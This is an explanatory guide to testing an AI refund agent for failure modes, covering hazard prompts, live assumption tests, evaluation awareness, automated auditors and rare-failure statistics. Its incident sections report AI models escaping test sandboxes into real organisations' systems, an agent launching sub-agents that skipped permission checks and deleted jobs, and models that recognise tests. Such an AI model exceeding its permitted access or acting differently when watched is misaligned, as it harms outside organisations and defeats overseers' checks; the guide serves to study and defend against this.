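Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that people who begin with an AI-written analysis spend their time checking its contents and little time looking for omissions. They may also drop a danger they noticed themselves because the AI's analysis doesn't include it. He recommends that people finish their own analysis first and then ask the model to look for gaps in it.

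He calculates that a team would find 68% of dangers if the model went first and 90% if the people did, but he chose the values behind these figures for illustration. He also cites better evidence, a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants weren't doing safety analysis, but writing a list first takes the refund company almost no extra work because its staff have already done so.

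### Shared blind spots

A model may miss the same failures as the people who built or use it. Suppose the refund company asks the model that runs its agent to list the agent's weaknesses. If the model's training didn't teach it to treat white text on a white background as suspicious, it may follow instructions hidden that way in an email and also leave this weakness off the list. Using another supplier's model for the review is better, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so both models may overlook the same things.

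Asking one model to play several experts doesn't solve this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of real experts' estimates on average. But the simulated experts agreed closely with each other, possibly because they lacked variety. Some of their answers also made little sense, such as estimating that an AI system would help less with a harder task than with an easier one.

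The model can also adopt mistakes from the company's description. If the page says that the order number identifies the customer, the model may accept that and look for problems elsewhere. *LITMUS* (2026) gave models cases from the AI Incident Database, along with claims that a risk did or did not apply. On claims that a risk did not apply, a model working alone made considerably more false positives than a system that searched the research literature first. The company should therefore avoid asking a model to confirm that something is safe.

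A developer shouldn't ask an AI model for risk ratings. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that models generally rated cybersecurity risks lower than human experts did.

### A prompt that asks for causes and evidence

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that simply asking a model to list hazards often produces answers that are inconsistently structured and hard to trace. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes other faults in such tools, including citing safety standards that don't exist and writing requirements too vague to test. The paper's own tool creates a blank for each of STPA's four checks on every command. The model has to fill each blank with an unsafe command or a reason why none applies, so it can't skip a check without anyone noticing.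 Models still differed greatly in how many unsafe commands they listed, from 45 to 183 per system.

The refund company can borrow this idea without building a tool:

> Here is a description of our refund agent, with a diagram of its commands. Consider only the "issue refund" command. List everyone it affects and everything the agent must know before giving it. Then describe how someone could be harmed if the agent doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or repeats it. For each failure, give the chain of causes, the person harmed, the line in the description that makes it possible, and the fact about our system that would rule it out. Name a real case if you know one, with a date and a source, or write "no case known". If one of the four failures doesn't apply, explain why. Don't rate the risks.

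The request to begin with people and information follows the pattern Morozumi and Hayashi saw in the best models, which broke the system into parts before looking for risks. They haven't tested whether asking for this helps a weaker model. For each failure, an employee can take a few minutes to check the fact that would rule it out.

The team should use the prompt in this order:

1. Remove customers' data from the description, along with any claims that the agent is safe.
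2. Run the prompt three times for each command, in a new conversation each time, on models from two suppliers.
3. Merge the answers by meaning. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names.
4. Open every source that the models cite, and check every fact that would rule a failure out.
5. Only then show the models the team's own list and ask what it lacks.

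In a hypothetical run, the models list 45 different possible failures, and two employees spend just over two hours checking them. The company already knew about 21. Another 15 are false, including a warning that the agent could leak card numbers, which it never receives. The remaining nine are new. In one, a thief buys goods with a stolen gift card and asks for the refund on a bank card, which turns the gift card into cash. The payment tool should send refunds only to the original method of payment.

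The company can also use this run to see what the models miss. It left the six failures in the premortem table out of the description, and the models found four of them. They missed the courier that nobody had booked and the empty boxes, two failures suggested by people whose job is to handle collections and returns.

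## Testing assumptions against the real system

A test is useful only if it would fail when the assumption is false. The refund company tried out its payment system with ten small refunds, and each one arrived once. This doesn't show that the payment firm never pays twice, because the double refund happens only when a payment is slow, and all ten went through quickly. The trial would have had the same result with the fault present.

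### From an assumption to a test

1. Write down what someone would see if the assumption were false. For the payment firm, that is two payments for one refund on a bank statement.
2. Choose the cheapest test that could produce that observation. A hundred more fast refunds would cost more than one slow refund and couldn't reveal the fault.
3. Run the test on the system that customers will use, with the same model, prompt, permissions and accounts. The copy on the engineer's laptop may have a safeguard that the live version lacks.
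4. Record the result, the date and the version tested, even if the result is unwelcome.

Before it runs the test, the team should agree on what result would show the assumption is wrong. Otherwise, an engineer who sees the agent miss one injury report may decide that the email was too odd to count.

Tests on a live system can do real damage, so employees should use orders they placed themselves and paid for with their own cards. The table shows three tests with invented results.

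| Assumption | What would refute it | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund is worth more than $200 | A larger payment | Send excessive requests straight to the payment tool | Refuted: the tool paid £200 |
| Each refund is paid once | Two payments on the bank statement | Hold back the payment firm's confirmation for 15 seconds | Survived: one payment |
| The agent passes every report of an injury to a person | A report with no ticket in the support lead's queue an hour later | Email 30 reports from private addresses | Refuted: two reports had no ticket |

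To test the $200 limit, the lead engineer bypasses the model and sends requests straight to the payment tool, as a model that ignored every rule would. If she instead emailed the agent to ask for $300 and the model refused, the request would never reach the code that enforces the limit, and the company would learn only that the model followed its instructions this time.

The tool rejects refunds of $201 and $200.01, but it pays a £200 refund on a British order. That refund is worth more than $200, but the code compares only the number with 200 and ignores the currency. The team had helped cause this problem by making the tool refund in the currency of the order, a change it made after reading about other companies' incidents. The tool also pays two refunds of $150 on the same order. The engineer changes the code to convert every amount to dollars and add up all the refunds on an order, then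 sends the same requests again.

The payment test checks a fix that is supposed to make the tool confirm that a refund has failed before repeating it. The engineer therefore delays the confirmation for longer than the ten seconds the tool waits. The finance manager checks the result on the bank statement because the tool's own log can miss a double payment. The assumption holds, but the payment firm could still pay a single request twice because of its own fault.

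The support lead checks the queue for the injury reports instead of trusting the agent's replies. Two reports were missing, both of them refund requests that mentioned a burn only in the last line. One missing report would have been enough to refute "every", though 30 successes wouldn't have shown how rare such misses are. The software now copies staff on any email containing words such as "burn" or "hospital", regardless of the model's output.

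### Anthropic's open internet connection

Large developers can also miss a simple test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measures a new model's ability to break into computers by giving it a simulated network and a hidden piece of text to retrieve. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the prompt told the models that they had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the exercises, and neither company knew it.

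Anthropic started looking only after an accident at OpenAI. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Two of the organisations had not noticed the access until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

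Only six runs were involved, about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, so someone reading a few hundred transcripts would probably have missed them. Trying to open a public web page from inside each environment would have taken seconds and could have revealed the open connection before any model used it.

Anthropic also assumed, without testing, that its review covered every run with internet access. It had relied on an AI agent to do the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company discovered this in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, then found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and disclosed it on 9 September.

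Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. It found no others as serious.

Anthropic names several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The two companies could have validated every route to the internet before the exercises began, monitored the logs as they ran, and read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to do the following:

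- Verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
- Have the model try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't.
- State limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection is open, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
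- Monitor each run live and end it if the model goes outside the exercise.

The refund company could make a similar mistake by writing "This is a test and no money will move" in its prompt. If someone leaves the real payment tool connected, the model will have a false reason to treat its refunds as harmless.

### Testing the explanation

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. The models had written this in their reasoning. But if that belief caused the behaviour, changing the belief should change the behaviour.

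Anthropic tested this on Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the incident that most worried the company. Researchers reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, adding clearer signs that the network was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, much the same as before. It stopped continuing by the same route only when told explicitly that the machine was on the public internet.

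These reruns couldn't reproduce the original conditions perfectly, but they were strong evidence against the first explanation. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the models were reckless about the harm this could do. It also says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

The investigation also used the incident transcripts to test safeguards. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Other new monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's statement that the environment was simulated. The refund company can test each new safeguard in the same way, by sending the agent emails that recreate other companies' incidents.

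### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that these filters had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, during which about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors' checks were too weak to keep out someone who wanted such a weapon.

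Nobody noticed because a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the system recorded no flagged exchanges from the contractors and sent none to reviewers. Anyone who checked would have seen no alerts, just as they would if the filter were working and nobody were misusing the model.

The developer can test whether the filter is working by sending a harmless message written to trigger it. The developer needs to send the message through every route people use to reach the model, then check that the filter blocks it and that an entry appears in the log. The finance manager at the refund company can also test the alert on daily refunds, by lowering the threshold to $50 for a day and seeing whether the alert arrives.

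The Next Web reports that after finding the gap, Anthropic ran a model over every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Staff read only transcripts the model had flagged, so this result depends on how well the model recognises misuse.

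Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist. Its previous report, in February 2026, had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, much as the London clinics' diagram had left out the family doctors. The August report corrected February's risk rating from "very low" to "low".

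The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another gap. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task, and it started other agents that skipped permission checks. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover any of them, and people found out only when one agent deleted many computing jobs. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice seriously misbehaving models, given how long the open internet connection went unnoticed.

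### Unrepresentative and leaked tests

A developer can test the right system and still learn little if the test inputs are unlike real ones. Employees at the refund company wrote all 200 of its test emails and planned to compare them with the first 500 real emails after release. They can do much of that comparison before release, using last year's mailbox. The support lead takes 100 emails from it and counts those of a kind missing from the tests, such as a reply in the middle of an argument, a photograph with no text, or a complaint about two orders at once. This takes an afternoon and could refute the assumption that the test emails resemble real ones.

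A model can also do well on an evaluation because it was trained on it, and may then repeat answers it would not have worked out for itself. Anthropic asked Claude to review the August report. According to The Next Web, one of Claude's criticisms was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data.

The refund company doesn't train its model, but its tests can still leak into the prompt. If the lead engineer keeps rewording the prompt until the agent handles all 200 emails correctly, the perfect score shows only that the prompt works on those 200. The support lead should set aside 50 real emails that the engineer never sees and use them only for the final test before release.

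The same problem affects lists of dangers. thezvi argues that if Anthropic designed its protections with the eight dangers on its list in mind, dealing with those eight is little evidence that the protections would work against others.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

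The researchers summarised these scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Their developers have since released stronger models, which probably recognise tests at least as well.

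These figures depend partly on how researchers measure them. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. All the judges also tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues attribute 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts to which model wrote them. Ideally, that share would be zero.

A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently during one. *EvalDetectBench* measured only the ability to recognise tests, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites evidence that the effect on behaviour may be small. In one study, only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when they had reason to think the setting was different. Another study found that models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested.

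However, models don't always write down what they recognise. Li and colleagues note that models without a written reasoning stage mention being tested less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. They also cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

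Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching, or more dangerous, if it behaves badly because it thinks nothing is real. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% rate is therefore a poor guide to what they would do on a real network.

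The refund company can test whether this matters for its own agent. An employee writes 50 pairs of emails, and the two emails in each pair make the same request. One comes from "Test Customer" about order 12345, and the other looks like a real customer's. If the agent is stricter with the obvious tests, the company can't rely on their results.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate how models would behave after release. The conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so their estimates apply best to the kinds of conversation that remained.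 Similarly, a company that tested its agent only on emails without attachments would learn nothing from those tests about how the agent handles attached photographs.

In a simple version of this method, a developer deletes the last reply from a recorded conversation with an old model and has the new model write its own. The earlier replies still come from the old model, and Li and colleagues found that traces of its style remained even after they replaced the last nine messages.

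A developer can also create a test by adding a line to a real conversation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts its tests from real, harmless coding sessions. It also describes a related method, LURE, which replays a real session and adds a single request that bears on safety. The refund company could take an exchange about a late parcel and add the line "By the way, the kettle burned my daughter's hand." This would test whether the agent notices an injury mentioned in the middle of an ordinary conversation, where it missed two of the 30 reports.

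For a broader test, the company could run the agent on 500 of last year's emails, with names removed, using a payment tool that records requests without paying them. Support staff would then compare each decision with what their colleagues did at the time. This test would miss tricks designed for an AI model, because last year's customers were writing to people. A customer's second email also depends on the answer to the first, so the recorded conversation stops making sense once the agent replies differently from the employee.

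Simulated customers avoid that last problem because they can respond to whatever the agent writes. The digital bank Nubank uses them to screen its customer-service agents, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank could run 100 conversations in under ten minutes. The simulations caught new faults in the agents' behaviour, tool calls that failed, and a set-up missing the software that reads the model's tool requests.

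Nubank's tests used the real descriptions of its tools, but tools that depend on stored data returned invented answers in the right format. A test like this could catch the refund agent asking for the wrong amount, but it couldn't reveal that the payment firm does pay slow requests. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems, and keeping the two matched required regular adjustment. Nubank also evaluates its agents with real customers, and uses the simulations to decide which versions are good enough to reach them.

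### Automated auditors

Writing realistic tests by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use models to write them. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses three models. The auditor invents a situation and simulates everyone and everything in it, including the user and any tool responses. The target is the model being tested. The judge reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) explains that developers first used Petri to search for situations that bring out harmful behaviour, and that later work also used it to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. These estimates mean little unless the auditor's situations are as varied as real ones, whereas a search needs to find only one convincing case.

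Petri's main weakness is that the auditor has to invent everything, so a fictional company may have contradictory files or a suspiciously neat emergency. To address this, some researchers have given the auditor real computer code to draw on, and a tool called Gram instructs the auditor to observe the target instead of trying to make it misbehave. The auditor's findings can also depend on the background material it gets, so two teams using the same tool on the same model may reach different conclusions.

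*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tested another remedy, criticising and revising the auditor's work. Auditors recreated tasks from real use, so that only the surroundings were invented. The target model then judged whether the improved recreations or ordinary Petri's versions of the same tasks were more realistic. The results made the researchers confident that criticism and revision can make the surroundings more realistic. But an audit that is more realistic than Petri's can still be easy to tell from real use.

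The refund company could use an automated auditor to try many versions of a trick from Microsoft's list, in which a customer mentions a false approval early on and asks for the money several emails later. If the agent agrees, the lead engineer should send the same emails through the real mailbox and see whether the payment tool pays. If the auditor finds nothing after a weekend, the company should still keep the limits in the payment tool, because they work whether or not the agent can recognise a test.

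## How much testing is enough

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 test emails without failing. If it then handles 50,000 conversations a month, it could still fail in about 150 of them. Reviewers can use similar calculations to estimate how many failure modes they have missed and how likely the next test is to show something new.

### What a clean run rules out

If the agent fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually find the value of p that makes this chance 5% and treat any higher failure rate as ruled out. That value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the limit is therefore about 3 in 1,000, or 150 failures in 50,000 conversations.

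This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and apply it to samples of more than 30. The rule also requires independent tests drawn at random from real use.

The company can turn the rule round and start from the number of failures it could accept.

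| Most failures a month the company could accept | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 500 | 300 |
| 50 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 150,000 |

The testing in the first row might be enough for clumsy wording. The last row requires testing on three months' worth of conversations before release, and even one leaked home address a month would be too many. Removing addresses from the lookup tool would do more to prevent leaks than any amount of testing.

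These figures apply only if nothing fails. With one failure in 1,000 tests, the limit rises to about 4.7 in 1,000, or 237 a month. If the engineer then fixes that failure, she needs 1,000 new emails with no failures to bring the limit back to 150 a month, because she has adjusted the agent to handle one of the old ones.

A set of 1,000 tests will usually miss rare failures. A failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance per use has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tests (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a 99.3% chance of appearing in a month of real use.

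The company can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these limits compounds their pessimism. If the company calculated a separate limit for each of ten failure modes and added them up, it would get 1,500 failures a month, even though the same 1,000 clean tests already show a limit of 150 for all ten combined.

### Aiming the tests

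A test that finds no harmful answers can be strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change a developer's estimate of the failure rate. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 prompts or to 1 in 200. After 520 prompts with no harmful answers, the size of a well-known public test set, the probability of the worse rate should fall from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result should lower it only to 44%.

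A better-aimed test can provide more evidence than a larger one. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that brings out harm 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in a safe one. One clean result from it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the harder case above. A procedure that brings out harm 90% of the time in both models provides no evidence of which one is safe, despite its high success rate.

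The company's delayed-refund test targets only the double payment, so the company still needs a random sample of emails to look for faults nobody thought of.

### Repeating the same test

A company that is short of test emails can't send each of its 200 emails five times and count that as 1,000 tests under the rule of three, because an agent that handles an email well once will probably handle it well again.

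*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When each model answered all four versions four times, they got all 16 answers right for 85.8% of families on average.

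Small differences between models on one try became large over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on whole families (63.0% against 92.4%).

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

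Despite this clustering, the variants were informative. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions. So the refund company would probably learn more from four rewordings of each email than from four repeats, though it should repeat some emails to catch answers that change from day to day.

The exam can't be used to estimate how often a model will fail at customer service, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had got wrong. But the results do suggest where to add tests. Errors in interpreting images made up 73% of the wrong answers. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 points on vision tasks. If the refund agent has to judge photographs of broken kettles, paying for more reasoning may not make those judgments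 reliable.

### What two reviewers both missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many in the next catch are marked. The same method, called capture–recapture, works on lists of failure modes.

Suppose the support lead finds 24 failure modes and the lead engineer, working separately, finds 18. Nine are on both lists, so the engineer found 37.5% of the support lead's 24. If she found the same share of all the others, the total is 18 / 0.375, or 48. The two reviewers have found 33 different failure modes (24 + 18 − 9), so about 15 remain undiscovered. In general, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of items they share.

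This estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction for small counts, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 46.5. The 95% range extends up to about 61, and the total can't be below the 33 already known. For the two hospital teams that listed 50 failures each and shared 17, the basic formula gives a total of 147, of which they had found 83.

The estimate is too low when reviewers think alike. Suppose the agent has 80 failure modes, 40 about software and 40 about parcels and customers. Two engineers each find 20 of the software failure modes and none of the others. Ten appear on both lists, so they estimate a total of 40. That is correct for software, but their lists contain no sign that the other 40 exist.

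Other mistakes also skew the estimate. If the reviewers divide the system between them, they will find almost none of the same failures, and the estimate will be far too high. The same happens if nobody notices that "pays twice" and "duplicate refund" are one failure. Treating two different failures as the same one makes the estimate too low.

A recent experiment shows how badly shared weaknesses can mislead. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to count AI agents' actions that were missing from every log. In the main test, he shut down the components that passed on two of the logs at the same moment, so both tended to lose records together. Using only those two logs, the 95% range contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. When he added a record of what the agents had left behind at the end, it did so in 269. (He had excluded another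 23 planned runs because of problems with their integrity.)

The third record helped because it didn't depend on the same components. For the same reason, a courier's list would be a better second list for the refund company than another engineer's. Theodoro also found that the method could fail without any warning in its output. In one simulation, the logs lost slightly more of the actions that the final record couldn't show. The range barely widened, but it then contained the true count only 18.7% of the time.

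Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people inspect a document or program. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method's assumptions don't fully hold in software work, so it underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Since the company has two reviewers, it should treat 48 as probably a minimum and keep looking.

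### How many reviewers to use

If each reviewer has a chance p of finding a given problem, the chance that at least one of k independent reviewers finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The figures people usually quote come from usability testing, in which researchers watch people use a product. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed 11 studies and found that a model of this kind described well how the number of problems found rose with the number of users or evaluators.

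Across several studies, one reviewer found 31% of the problems on average. At that rate, three reviewers would find 67% and five would find 84%, which is where the common advice to test with five users comes from. But the rate varied widely between studies. At 10%, five reviewers would find only 41% of the problems, and it would take 22 to find 90%.

Even a correct average can mislead, because some problems are much harder to find than others. Suppose half the problems are easy to find and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding any given easy problem and a 2% chance of finding any given hard one. The average is still 31%, but five reviewers would find 99% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, or 54% overall.

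The refund company can estimate p from its own lists instead of using someone else's figure. If there are 48 failure modes, the support lead found 50% of them and the engineer found 37.5%. A third reviewer who finds failures at about their average rate would find six or seven of the remaining 15, and a fourth would find about four more. If the third reviewer finds 12 new ones, the estimate of 48 was probably too low. This check is easy to run, and it works best if the third reviewer does a different job from the first two.

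### The chance of a new kind of failure

Test results can also indicate what share of real use would produce a kind of failure that never appeared in the tests.

In Good–Turing estimation, the chance that the next test shows something new is roughly the number of kinds of result seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

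Suppose the company replays 500 old emails and finds nine kinds of failure, five of which occur only once. The chance that the next email produces a new kind of failure is about 5/500, or 1%. The estimate uses the failures seen only once because the company nearly missed them, and a slightly different sample would have contained other rare failures instead. If real emails resemble the sample, about 500 conversations a month would fail in ways that the tests had not shown.

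Like the rule of three, this estimate requires independent tests from the same source as real use. It is also rough for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds however common or rare the various kinds are. For 500 tests, the guarantee is only that the estimate will be within about 23 percentage points of the truth in 95% of samples. For 50,000 tests, the margin is 2.3 points. Errors are usually much smaller than this worst case, but five is a small count, and another 500 emails could easily give two or nine.

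If the company sees no failures, an estimate based on counting kinds of failure will be zero, which is too optimistic. In that case, the company should use the rule of three or count something broader than failures.

Software testers use fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it misbehave. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is like an insect, and the path it takes through the program is its species. A fuzzer may find thousands of species before it finds an error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the chance that the next input reveals a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error, because the first error would itself be a new species.

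Böhme tested the method by running a popular fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably little bias and improved with more inputs, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based partly on what earlier ones had revealed. A tester can therefore use the estimates to judge whether another week of testing is worthwhile.

The refund company could count sequences of actions, such as "look up order, look up order, issue refund, reply". If 20 of 1,000 test conversations contain a sequence that occurs only once, about 2% of future conversations will contain a sequence that didn't appear in testing. But this estimate doesn't cover failures within a familiar sequence, such as a polite reply that makes a false promise. Staff need to label those failures as separate kinds to include them in the count.

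One example of a situation may not be enough either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that occur in the data fewer than a set minimum number of times. If the company has only one test email in Portuguese, the plain method counts Portuguese as seen, but the extended method with a minimum of 30 counts it as a blind spot.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even when every test passes, some may have come closer to failing than others. The same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures in a much larger number of queries than they test. A simple version has four steps:

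1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). For many kinds of data, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

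An invented example shows how the line works. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 emails gets an undeserved refund once in 10,000 tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 emails does so once in 1,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks to three-quarters of its size when the number of emails rises tenfold. If that continues, the exponent for the worst of 10,000 emails is −2.25, a probability of about 1 in 178. For the worst of 100,000 emails, or two months of use, the exponent is about −1.69, a probability of about 1 in 49.

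Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using automatically generated requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

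This forecast is useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but not for promising a particular failure rate. It depends on only ten queries, so one unusual query can change it a lot. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source and didn't study attackers who adapt to the model.

Measuring the probabilities is also expensive for a company that has to send each email thousands of times. But most of the experiments used the probability of one specific output, which a developer with the right access can calculate directly.

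*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer samples. It samples from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered version. For example, if the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original was 2,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of that size from about 500 samples.

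It also showed how much a model's answers can depend on wording. A small Llama model had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, but a 28% chance with the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings. The method involves altering the model, which requires access to its internal workings, so a company that only rents a model can't use it.

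Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's answers. They search in stages for worse and worse behaviour. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second and a tenth of those reach the third, the probability of reaching the third is 1 in 1,000. They estimated such probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. But they tested only for overlong and repetitive answers, using prompts assembled from another model's vocabulary, and they say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

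Replaying real conversations is more promising for that purpose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared OpenAI's forecasts of how often behaviours would occur with the rates observed after release, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

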